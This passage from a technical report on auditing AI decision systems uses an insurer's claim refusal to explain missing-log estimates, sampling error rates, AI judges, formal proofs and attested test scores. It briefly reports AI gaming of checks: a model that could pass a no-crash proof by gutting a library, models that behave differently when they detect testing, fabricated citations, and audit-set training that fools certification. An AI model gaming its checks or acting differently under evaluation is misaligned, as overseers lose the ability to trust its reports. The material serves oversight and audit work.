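Some refusals may be missing from both records, and the overlap can provide an estimate of how many. Suppose 900 refusals appear in both, 60 only in the mail system and 30 only in the log. The log then contains 900 of the 960 refusals that the mail system recorded, or 93.75%. If it also caught 93.75% of those the mail system missed, its 30 extra entries came from a total of 32, and 2 refusals are in neither record. In general:

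missing from both ≈ (only in the first × only in the second) / in both

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a version of this method on AI agents' actions while the logging software was being shut down and restarted. When the method compared activity logs with the final state of the system the agents had worked on, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs (97%). Technical problems ruled out another 23 runs, and counting those as failures lowers the rate to 90%. With only two activity logs, which failed at the same times, the interval contained the true number in just 10 runs.

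The estimate can also be badly wrong without any sign of it. In one simulation, the logs were a fifth more likely to lose actions that left no trace in the final state, and the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time. The method is therefore suited to accidental losses, and won't reveal refusals that the insurer deliberately keeps out of both records.

### Receipts from the receiving system

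An independent record can also come from outside the insurer. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that any outside service an AI agent contacts should write a receipt. If the insurer's system told a bank to pay a claim, the bank would sign a record of the instruction and its result, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner could read it, and publish it in a transparency log. Neither the agent nor the company running it could forge the receipt without the bank's key. Creating a receipt took about half a millisecond on a laptop.

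In the burst-pipe case, the insurer probably owns the agent, so an auditor would need the insurer's help to decrypt the receipts. Figuera suggests encrypting each receipt so that a regulator could decrypt it too, but hasn't built this.

Like bank records, these receipts can miss refusals, because no receipt exists if the agent doesn't contact a service. A service could also collude with the insurer, and the log's operator could return only 10 of 20 receipts, each with a valid proof. The biggest obstacle is that services have little reason to take part. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

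An outside service can also sign a fact that a decision depends on. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes a scheme in which each signed statement is tied to one action and expires after a set time. A weather service could confirm that there was no flood on the day the homeowner's pipe burst, and nobody could reuse the statement for another claim, although the weather service could still be wrong.

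### The privacy cost of a second record

A second record can duplicate someone's medical reports or photographs of their home. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second writer keep only the fields needed for the decision rule, and limit who can see them and for how long. To show that no refusal letter is missing from the log, the mail system needs to record only the case number, the date and perhaps a hash of the letter. To check whether the model received the plumber's invoice, the auditor would also need at least a hash of each document.

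*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts the contents of every event by default and lets the operator disclose events one at a time. Even with the contents hidden, anyone who reads the public log in Figuera's scheme can see which service signed each receipt and which receipts belong together, and that alone could be sensitive if several came from a cancer clinic. Nobody can delete an entry from an append-only log, so it is safer to publish only hashes, with random data mixed in to prevent guessing, and to keep the documents where they can be deleted.

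### Citations and reasoning in the log

The homeowner's entry may include the policy clauses the model cited and the reasoning it wrote before its answer. Both are model output, so they need checking even if the log is complete and unaltered.

Models often misjudge their own evidence. The three models in *Hearsay* had to quote the passages that supported their answers, and 4%, 7% and 15% of their quotations weren't in the material. They also overestimated by 18 to 55 percentage points how often their evidence came from something other than the agent's own words. Dai and colleagues had a harness add an invented sentence to 14 records, then asked Claude what had happened in each run. Claude quoted the sentence as the agent's own report every time.

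To check a citation, the auditor finds the passage in the stored copy of the document, judges whether it supports the decision, and confirms from the software's retrieval record that the model had the document. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a way to help with the last step, in which the software that runs a model's searches signs a numbered receipt for each one. If the model cites a search that never happened, no receipt will match. The receipts don't protect against fabrication by the operator, who controls the software that signs them.

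An auditor can check only part of the reasoning text. If the model wrote that the homeowner's application doesn't mention an earlier leak, the auditor can check that against the application, but can't tell from the log whether that thought led to the refusal.

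## Checking outputs against the truth

With a complete log, the auditor knows what the system decided in every case but not which decisions were right. To find that out, they need an answer that doesn't come from the system under audit. There are five usual ways to get one:

| Method | When the auditor can use it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Re-performance: an expert does the task again, and the auditor compares the results | The full file and a qualified person are available | The expert makes a mistake, perhaps the same one as the model |
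| Independent record | Somebody else recorded the fact in question | The record is false or concerns a slightly different fact |
| Later outcome | Events eventually reveal the answer | The outcome comes too late, or the decision prevents it |
| Recalculation or testing | A formula or specification determines the answer | The formula or test leaves something out |
| Formal proof | Somebody can state the requirement in mathematics | The stated requirement differs from the intended one |

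A single insurance claim can require several of these checks. Bank records can confirm that the homeowner paid her premium, and a subtraction can confirm the payout. Checking whether the flood exclusion applies to a burst pipe requires re-performance.

To check the model's refusal of a claim, the auditor gives an adjuster the policy, the application, the photographs and the invoices, but not the model's answer, because people who see an answer first tend to agree with it. The documents should come from the homeowner where possible, in case the insurer's software dropped one. The adjuster reads the exclusion and concludes that the refusal was wrong. The check could still fail if the adjuster learned the job from a claims manual that wrongly treats burst pipes as floods, and the insurer put the same manual in the model's prompt. The auditor should therefore use at least some adjusters from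 outside the company.

Recalculation and testing take much less work, so the auditor can apply them to every output. But a test detects only the kinds of errors it was designed to detect. A payout program that subtracts the $500 deductible twice returns $3,800 instead of $4,300 without crashing, so it will pass a test for crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures automated tools detect.

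### What a random sample shows

Having adjusters redo every decision would cost as much as not using the model, so the auditor draws a random sample from the case register. Suppose they draw 300 decisions and the adjusters find 12 wrong. The error rate in the sample is 4%, but another 300 would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard formula, gives a range for the true rate:

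[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the error rate in the sample, *n* is the number of cases, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Such intervals contain the true rate in about 95% of samples. With 12 errors in 300 cases, the range is 2.3% to 6.9%. If the register lists only 1,000 cases, the sample is a large share of them and the correct range is a little narrower. Khaitan and colleagues used the same formula for the model that settled 9 of 87 conjectures, which gave a range of 5.5% to 18.5%.

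The insurer claims an error rate of at most 5%. In a sample of 300, the claim is supported if the adjusters find 7 or fewer errors, and contradicted if they find 23 or more. Anything in between, such as 12 errors, is inconclusive. Halving the width of the range of plausible error rates takes about four times as many cases. If the auditor checked 1,200 decisions and found 48 errors, again 4%, the range would be 3.0% to 5.3%, and its upper end would still be slightly too high to support the claim.

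When the adjusters find no errors at all, there is a simpler rule. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance that *n* random cases are all correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *e*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *e*, ln(1 − *e*) is about −*e*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. An insurer therefore needs about 60 clean cases to support the claim that fewer than 5% of decisions are wrong, 300 for fewer than 1%, and 3,000 for fewer than 0.1%.

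Refusals need their own sample because, if a fifth of decisions are refusals, a sample of 300 decisions contains only about 60 of them. Two errors among those 60 would put the refusal error rate anywhere from 0.9% to 11.4%. An auditor who mainly cares about people in the homeowner's position should draw 300 refusals.

Even an excellent result doesn't show that the homeowner's refusal was correct. A 1% error rate means that about one decision in a hundred is wrong, and hers could be one of those. Errors also tend to cluster. Suppose the model misreads the flood exclusion in every burst-pipe case where the policy contains one, so that it decides all of these cases wrongly, including hers. If they make up 0.5% of the total, a random sample of 300 has a 22% chance (0.995³⁰⁰) of containing none of them. The sample supports a conclusion about the insurer's decisions as a whole, but somebody has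 to read her policy to answer her complaint.

### Using an AI model as a judge

Adjusters are slow and expensive, so many organisations use a second model, called an AI judge, to mark the first model's outputs as right or wrong.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that GPT-4, used as a judge, agreed with people's preferences between two chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But people can prefer a well-written answer that is wrong, so this agreement isn't evidence that a judge can recognise a correct insurance decision. A judge that re-decides a claim is attempting the same task as the models in *InsClaimBench*, which all did much worse than the human experts. Newer models may well do better, but the insurer would have to show that on its own files.

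Judges are also biased towards models like themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models improved. If the judge, like the first model, reads "flood" as including burst pipes, it will approve the refusal of the homeowner's claim, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Using a judge from a different developer probably helps, since the two models that Tan and colleagues compared shared few of their persistent errors. The auditor should still test the judge on cases where the first model is known to have been wrong.

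### Correcting a judge's error count

The judge's flags can't be read directly as an error rate. Suppose a judge catches 80% of wrong decisions and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. If 40 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, the results are:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Correct decisions | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 8% of decisions, twice the true error rate, and most of its flags are false alarms. The auditor sees only the bottom row, but can work backwards. If *e* is the true error rate, the share of decisions flagged is 0.80*e* + 0.05(1 − *e*). Rearranging gives:

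*e* = (share flagged − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 4%

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges, using accuracy instead of error. If the judge passes 92% of decisions, the corrected accuracy is (0.92 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 96%.

The auditor doesn't know the 80% and the 5% exactly and has to estimate them from a calibration set, meaning decisions that adjusters have already marked as right or wrong. If the judge wrongly flags 5 of 100 correct decisions in that set, its true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. At 2%, the formula gives an error rate of 7.7%, but at 11% it gives −4.3%, which is impossible.

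*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) used a version of the correction for judges that choose between two answers, and 30 of the 35 corrected accuracies were impossible values above 100%. In 28 of them, even the lower end of the 95% interval was above 100%. The paper treats these values as a sign that the correction failed and relies on the uncorrected figures. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that small calibration sets make corrected estimates unstable. Its diagnostics can show that a comparison between models is unreliable, but they don't fully fix the comparison if the judge is poor.

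Using the judge can make the estimate less accurate. Suppose the calibration set is a random sample of 1,000 recent decisions, 40 of them wrong. The sample alone gives an estimate of 4% for the error rate, typically off by about 0.6 percentage points. If the auditor instead uses the sample to calibrate the judge, runs the judge on 100,000 more decisions and applies the correction, the estimate is typically off by about 1 point. The correction is more useful when the calibration set alone can't give a rate, for instance because the auditor deliberately chose many wrong decisions for it. It also relies on the judge catching errors as often in the new decisions as in the calibration set, which may stop being true if the insurer changes its model.

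A judge can be more useful for finding errors than for counting them. In the table above, an adjuster who reads the 80 flagged decisions finds 32 of the 40 errors. The adjuster would have to read about 800 decisions chosen at random to find as many.

### Formal proof

A formal proof is the strongest evidence that an output is correct. Somebody writes the statement in a precise language such as Lean or Rocq, and a person or a model writes a proof in the same language. A small program called the kernel then checks every step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

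The kernel checks only the steps, so the model's confidence doesn't affect whether a proof is accepted. Before starting work, the model that Khaitan and colleagues studied gave itself a 50% chance of settling a conjecture about surfaces in a round sphere, and it succeeded. It gave itself a 90% chance on another conjecture, about the index of a minimal surface, and failed. The certificate for the first conjecture, which is the file the kernel accepted, would be just as good if the model had given itself a 99% chance.

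Nobody has to read the proof either, which matters now that models write very long proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems, but the theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* above 2. In November, Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 160-year-old conjecture, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Six checkers accepted the proof, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026).

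A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three within a day because of errors. Novaknown adds that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files didn't state the theorem that the paper claimed. The kernel couldn't detect these mismatches because the paper isn't part of its input.

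Software can also pass a proof check without doing what people wanted. When a model writes a program together with its proof, *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) separately checks whether the verifier accepts the proof, whether the proof refers to the specification, and whether the specification expresses what people wanted. The paper proposes an automatic test for the second check, but the test can't detect a specification that is true of everything. If a programmer defines "valid refusal letter" as a condition that every text meets, any program that writes refusal letters will pass with a valid proof.

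### When the proved statement isn't the intended one

In the conjecture study, the model answered 11 conjectures that were open when it made its forecasts, but Khaitan and colleagues counted only 9 of the answers as successes. The other two have valid certificates, but they address questions that nobody meant to ask.

The first concerns an equation for a curved surface in which a quantity is raised to a power *a*. The conjecture was that, for any *a* outside the range from −2/3 to −1/3, only quadratic surfaces satisfy the equation (given some other conditions). The model chose *a* = 0. Any positive number to the power 0 is 1, so the quantity becomes constant and the equation holds for every surface of the required kind. The model could then offer ½(*x*² + *y*²) + *x*⁴, which isn't quadratic, as a counterexample. This refutes the conjecture as the researchers wrote it, but not for any value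 of *a* at which the equation restricts which surfaces satisfy it.

In the second case, the researchers had left out the condition that surfaces have whole-number weights. The model took a flat plane and added parallel planes closer and closer to it, each with a tiny fractional weight. This was a valid counterexample to the conjecture as they had written it, but the original doesn't allow fractional weights.

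Neither of these certificates assumes anything beyond the standard axioms of mathematics. Several of the nine genuine solutions do, because Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, doesn't yet contain all the geometry they need. For example, the certificates for two related conjectures about magnetic fields prove them only on the assumption that a certain sequence of approximations has a limit. That assumption may be standard, but the kernel didn't check it, so a geometer has to. An auditor who ranked certificates by how few assumptions they make would rank the two failures near the top.

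Khaitan and colleagues used back-translation to check that the formal statements matched the written ones. One model translated each Lean statement into literal English, with instructions to keep any mistakes. A separate model compared the English with the written statement and listed discrepancies, such as a missing condition or a changed conclusion. In an earlier draft, this check caught one statement missing a scaling step and another missing part of its conclusion. In the final versions, the second model rated all 13 pairs faithful, including the two that answer the wrong question. The researchers' written versions of those two had already lost the conditions, so faithful translations lost them too, and only a comparison with the original papers could have revealed the omission.

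An insurer could have the same problem if it formalised its policies. Suppose somebody translates the flood exclusion as "the policy does not cover damage caused by water". A model could then prove that the policy excludes the burst pipe, and the kernel would accept the proof. Formal proof works well for the payout formula, but most of the work on the exclusion is deciding what the words mean, which happens before the proof begins.

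### What the proofs for 123 libraries cover

The largest recent use of formal proof on ordinary software shows how much depends on the exact statement being proved. Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. (A library is code that other programs reuse, for instance to compress files.) The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Verifying a single operating-system kernel, seL4, once took about 20 person-years.

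The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed random data to a library to see whether it crashes. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the project turned these tests into proofs:

1. Software compiles the library and its fuzz test into one program, with extra checks that turn an invalid memory access into a crash.
2. It combines the program with formal models of the processor and the operating system, and automatically generates the statement "this program never crashes".
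3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the process starts again with the patched program.

Claude could have cheated at the last step by rewriting the library to do nothing, so that it couldn't crash. The project therefore penalised patches, gave credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged every patch for review.

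For each of 239 fuzz tests, the proof shows that on every input smaller than 64 megabytes the program finishes normally, without a memory error or a failed check. It assumes a single-threaded program running on a modelled RISC-V processor, with a modelled version of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) notes that these assumptions exclude problems from multithreading, code loaded while the program runs, and faulty hardware. Some of the proofs also apply only to the patched version of the program, so they don't protect anyone still running the old one.

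Within those limits, the guarantee is far stronger than testing can provide. The project found hundreds of bugs, including some that random testing would be unlikely to find because they appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

However, the proof covers only what the fuzz test does with the library. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small invented library that reads data in pieces. The library should limit each read to the data that remains, but it mistakenly uses the total size as the limit. Its fuzz test reads once from the start, where the two limits are equal, so the proof that the test never crashes is correct. Suppose another program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte source and then asks for 40 more. Only 24 remain, but 40 is less than 64, so the library allows the request and reads 16 bytes past the end of the source.

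Lim and colleagues propose replacing fuzz tests with programs that try every legal sequence of calls, and have published such programs for 29 libraries. Proving these programs is harder, and they leave it as an open challenge. Such a proof would show that a library gives right answers only if the test checks them. Some tests do, for example by compressing a file, decompressing it and comparing the result with the original.

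Other recent projects are also careful about what they proved. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), which verifies a small operating-system kernel called xv6 with Claude's help, claims to prove a precise theorem, not that xv6 is vaguely "correct or bug-free". Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe in *AlphaProof Code* how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules. That is 250 times less to review, but still a lot, and a mistake in any of those lines could make the theorem weaker than it looks.

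People can also test a specification. In another part of Anthropic's project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python, along with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. The proof doesn't show that the description is accurate, so the developers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one, according to OpenNET. The results matched 99.95% of the time, and the differences were known edge cases.

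### When experts disagree

For many outputs there is no proof, and the experts who should supply the right answer disagree or make mistakes, which can substantially distort the measured error rate. Suppose the insurer's model is wrong in 4% of cases and an adjuster in 3%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If there are only two possible decisions, they will disagree in 0.04 × 0.97 + 0.96 × 0.03, or 6.8%, of cases. An auditor who counts every disagreement as the model's mistake will wrongly conclude that the model exceeds the 5% limit.

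It therefore helps to have a second adjuster decide each case and a third settle disagreements, as the insurer's claim specifies. The auditor should not send back for review only the cases in which the adjusters contradict the model. Doing so corrects the adjusters' mistakes that count against the model, but not the mistakes that the model also made, so the model will look slightly more accurate than it is.

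Some disagreements remain no matter how many adjusters review the case, because the policy is unclear. The auditor can treat these decisions like missing records. If the adjusters agree that 9 of 300 decisions were wrong and can't settle another 12, the error rate in the sample is between 3% and 7%. The parties can narrow this range by agreeing on a tie-breaker in advance. American courts often read an ambiguous term against the insurer that wrote it, so one reasonable rule is to count a refusal as wrong if it depends on a reading that competent adjusters dispute.

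### When the truth comes late

If an insurer uses a model to estimate the cost of settling an injury lawsuit, the final cost may not be known for years. By then the insurer will probably have replaced the model.

Past statistics can sometimes stand in for the outcome. When Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death, they didn't wait for anyone to die. They calculated the chance that each guess was close enough from official US life tables, which give the probability of dying at each age. Say someone is 98, the guess is 100, and it counts as right if it is within a year. Suppose the probability of dying is 30% at 98, 30% at 99, 35% at 100 and 40% at 101. The chance that the guess is right is then:

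0.7 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.35 + 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.4 = 51%

This method also shows the highest accuracy the information allows. The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time on average, and the reasoning models were right 54.2% of the time. Without the first figure, an auditor might have dismissed the models for being wrong almost half the time, even though they were close to the limit. But the tables help only if the future resembles the past, and because they describe large groups, they can't show whether a guess about one person will turn out to be right.

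### When a decision hides its own outcome

Some decisions prevent anyone from finding out whether they were right. If a bank's model refuses a loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

Suppose a bank's model approves 800 of 1,000 loan applicants, and 40 of those approved default. The bank knows that 95% of its approvals turned out well, but it doesn't know how many of the 200 refused applicants would have repaid. If none would have, the model made 40 mistakes, and if all would have, it made 240. The overall error rate is therefore between 4% and 24%, and more data on approved loans won't narrow that range. Retraining the model on those loans doesn't solve the problem either, because they contain no information about the kinds of applicants the old model always refused.

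The most direct solution is to approve a few of the refused applicants at random. If the bank lends to 20 of the 200 and 12 repay, it can estimate that about 60% of the refused applicants would have repaid, with a range of 39% to 78%. The bank loses money on the other 8 loans, but it can limit its losses by keeping the loans small. In other settings this approach may be unacceptable, since a hospital can't discharge random patients whom its model classifies as too ill to leave.

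Even with these results, the auditor has to decide what counts as a mistake. An applicant with a 60% chance of repaying is a bad risk for most lenders, so refusing them may have been right even if they would have repaid. If the bank's stated policy is to lend to anyone with at least a 90% chance, the auditor should test whether the refused applicants fell below 90% as a group. With 12 repayments out of 20, the group was almost certainly below that threshold.

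The insurer can check the burst pipe decision more easily, because refusing to pay doesn't change what the policy covers. Checking would be harder if the model had refused the claim as suspected fraud and the insurer had closed the file without investigating. To learn how often such claims are fraudulent, the insurer would have to investigate a random sample of them, including some that seem too small to justify the effort.

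## Combining the evidence in one audit

An attestation shows which model ran, but not how often that model is right. An auditor can add this evidence by having trusted hardware run an accuracy test. The hardware gives the model cases with known answers, then signs a statement containing the model's hash, the test and the score. If a later decision carries an attestation with the same hash, the score is evidence about the model that made the decision.

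### Running the test in a TEE

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure for a provider that won't show its weights and an auditor who won't show the test questions. For the insurer's model, it could work like this:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on a test program and a set of test cases, such as 1,000 files that adjusters have already decided.
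2. A TEE starts from published software, creates an encryption key, and attests both the software and the key.
3. The provider and the auditor each check this attestation. The provider then encrypts the weights with the TEE's key and sends them, and the auditor does the same with the test program and cases.
4. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the rest of the system, and outputs only the overall score.
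5. The TEE signs a statement that links the model's hash and the test's hash to the score, and publishes it in a transparency log.
6. Later, a TEE that serves the model to customers downloads the statement, hashes the weights that the provider loads, and stops if the hashes differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the question, the answer, the model and the test score.

The homeowner's refusal could then come with evidence that the model behind it got, say, 960 of 1,000 test cases right.

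The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B in Amazon's isolated environments, which have no GPU. One test used 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

| | TEE | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the GPU with the ordinary processor. At these rates, 1,000 refusal letters of 300 tokens each would cost about $17 and take 45 hours, plus the time to read the files. An insurer can easily afford that, but the same audit would be impractical for a much larger model.

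The TEE probably didn't reduce accuracy, since accuracy was about as low on the ordinary processor. To fit the model into memory, Schnabl and colleagues compressed it to 4 bits per weight, and it often gave answers that their software couldn't read. Excluding those answers, its accuracy in the TEE was 57.4%.

The procedure also lets a provider test a compressed model and serve the full one, with an attestation that the compressed model was derived from the full one. The score then describes a model that customers never use. The auditor should insist on testing the version that the provider serves.

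### Attested tests on a GPU

Newer hardware removes most of the overhead. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses a confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The paper's "proof of evaluation" contains hashes of the model, its tokenizer, the test data and the score, along with the GPU's attestation. The virtual machine's own measurement covers the test software. The paper defines similar statements for fine-tuning, compression and individual answers. An auditor could use these to trace a refusal back through a compressed model to the original one.

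A large test set may have to stay on an ordinary disk, where the machine's operator could replace hard cases with easy ones after the TEE has hashed them. PAL\*M therefore hashes each case, together with its position, as the program reads it, and multiplies these hashes modulo a large prime. The order in which the program reads the cases doesn't affect the product, but replacing a case does.

On MMLU, the additional measurements took up 0.9–2.5% of the running time when the test data fitted in memory, and 7.7–11.2% when the data stayed on disk. These figures exclude the overhead of the TEE itself. Attesting a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B raised the running time from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, mainly because the system had to hash 15 GB of weights. For a session of 50 prompts, the running time rose only from 227 to 256 seconds. An insurer should therefore hash the model once and then use it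 for many claims.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists attested evaluations as a use of TEEs, but describes GPU protection as limited to a single GPU. Asad and Grunseid's tests on eight GPUs show that this limit no longer holds. Physical attacks are a harder problem. PAL\*M's security analysis excludes them, so an insurer that keeps the server in its own office might be able to forge a test score as well as an attestation.

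### Attesting a check of each answer

An operator can have a second program check every answer and attest that the check took place, instead of testing the model in advance. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, did this with a fact checker that searches the web. The checker took 20.4 seconds per answer in a TEE, compared with 16.0 seconds outside it, and producing the attestation took another 0.1 seconds.

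The attestation shows that the checker ran, but the checker is often wrong. It caught 81% of the false answers but also flagged 39% of the true ones. Because its code is public, a dishonest developer could look for false answers that get past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising their system as proof of safety. Attestation would help the insurer mainly with exact checks, such as recalculating the payout.

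### Proving a test score

A zero-knowledge proof can replace the trusted hardware. In early work on small models, *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proved each answer to a set of test questions and tied all the proofs to one hash of the weights. The provider can publish every answer with its proof, or add a further proof that reveals only the score. An auditor should prefer the answers, because they can be used later to calculate the error rate for refusals.

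*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit for larger models. The provider commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the test cases. The provider then runs the model on those cases and proves the resulting score. For 512 tokens, the estimated proving time was 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second. But these times are sums of measurements of separate operations on synthetic data, not measurements of a complete proof on a real model. At 131 seconds each, 1,000 test cases would take about 36 hours, and an insurance file is usually much longer than 512 tokens.

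The auditor also has to choose the right score. By default, the system proves the model's loss, which for a single-token answer is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. Suppose one model gives the right decision a probability of 99% in 96 cases out of 100 and 1% in the other four. Its average loss is 0.19. A model that gives the right decision a probability of 60% every time has a worse average loss of 0.51, but it makes no mistakes at temperature 0. The system allows other scores, so an auditor who cares about wrong decisions should ask for a count of them.

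### How a valid test score can mislead

The company being audited may have seen the test cases in advance. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical insurer that saves money by denying claims and sees the audit cases before it commits to a model. The insurer trains the model on those cases with the right answers, then adds slightly altered copies of each one, all labelled "deny". The model learns to decide the audit cases correctly and to deny nearly everyone else. In one experiment of this kind, a model had over 99% accuracy on the audit cases, which a valid proof could certify, but under 30% on new cases from the same source.

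Some of the attacks worked even when the provider had seen only a small part of the audit data. Luck and colleagues found six of nine published certification schemes at least partly vulnerable. The remedy is for the auditor to make the provider commit to its model, then test that model on fresh cases. In Liang's system, the provider sees the test cases after committing, so the auditor can use them only once. Schnabl's procedure keeps the test cases secret, so reusing them is safer.

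A test can also differ from real work. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that the data a system receives may change after the test. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites research in which simulated safety audits seemed less realistic than matching records of real use in 95% of comparisons. The paper proposes running such audits through the same agent software that customers use, with matching prompts and tools. The insurer's auditor can do the same with real past files.

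Finally, the operator may change something other than the model. Suppose the insurer adds "if in doubt, refuse" to its prompt in June. The weights still have the same hash, so the model's good test score still appears to apply to every refusal. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) notes that such settings can make a model behave differently for different regions, groups of customers or dates, and argues for auditing the deployed system. Tests that identify a model from its answers may wrongly report a new model when only the prompt has changed, because, according to *CertClaim* (2026), they assume that the deployment never changes.

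The insurer should therefore hash the prompt, claims rules and tools together with the weights, both for the test and for each decision. Matching hashes would show that the system was the same, but *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* says that whether a test result carries over to a new deployment can't be determined from records. The paper also recommends comparing the system with a trivial baseline. If 90% of claims should be paid, a program that approves every claim is right 90% of the time.

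### The insurer's audit in numbers

The system may be less accurate in use than it was on the test, so the auditor also needs to check real decisions. Suppose the insurer claims that its system got at most 5% of all its decisions wrong in the twelve months to October. The insurer's payments system, which the AI team doesn't run, has an entry for each of the 100,000 decisions made in that period, with an amount of zero for refusals. The model log contains 99,400 decisions, all of which match an entry in the payments system, so 600 are missing from the log.

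The auditor divides the logged decisions into two bands by confidence score and draws a random sample from each. Adjusters then decide the sampled cases without seeing the model's answers:

| Confidence | Logged decisions | Checked | Wrong | Error rate | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or higher | 89,460 (90%) | 600 | 12 | 2% | 1,789 |
| Below 0.9 | 9,940 (10%) | 400 | 80 | 20% | 1,988 |

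Weighting each band by its share of the decisions gives the overall error rate:

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

Without the weighting, 92 errors in 1,000 checks would give 9.2%.

For the margin of error, the auditor squares each band's share, multiplies it by *e*(1 − *e*)/*n*, where *e* is the error rate and *n* the number of checks, and adds the results:

√(0.9² × 0.02 × 0.98/600 + 0.1² × 0.20 × 0.80/400) ≈ 0.0055

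Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 1.1 percentage points, so the error rate for logged decisions is probably between 2.7% and 4.9%. A plain random sample of 1,000 would have had a margin of about 1.2 points, so using the bands reduced the margin only slightly.

All of this depends on the auditor drawing the sample at random. Choi and colleagues give a formula for what an auditor can conclude from the checked answers without that assumption. Here, the auditor can conclude only that between 0.1% and 99.1% of the logged decisions are wrong, because nobody has checked the other 98,400.

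An AI judge probably wouldn't save the adjusters much work. Choi and colleagues compared audits in which people check the answers directly with audits in which an AI judge checks them and people measure its error rates to correct the results. Even under favourable assumptions, the judge reduced the number of human checks in only 6 of 56 pairings of models on one exam, and in none on another. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers, it was right 84% of the time, but the audit still needed about four times as many human checks as one done entirely by people.

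### Where the errors are

About 47% of the estimated errors (1,789 of 3,777) are in the high-confidence band. The average confidence there was 0.99, which implies an error rate of 1%, or about 895 errors. The adjusters found errors at twice that rate, 12 in a sample of 600. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of that size would contain 12 or more errors only about 2% of the time, so the model is probably overconfident.

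Reviewing all 9,940 low-confidence decisions would catch slightly more than half of the errors, but it would leave about 1,800 wrong decisions in place.

### The 600 missing decisions

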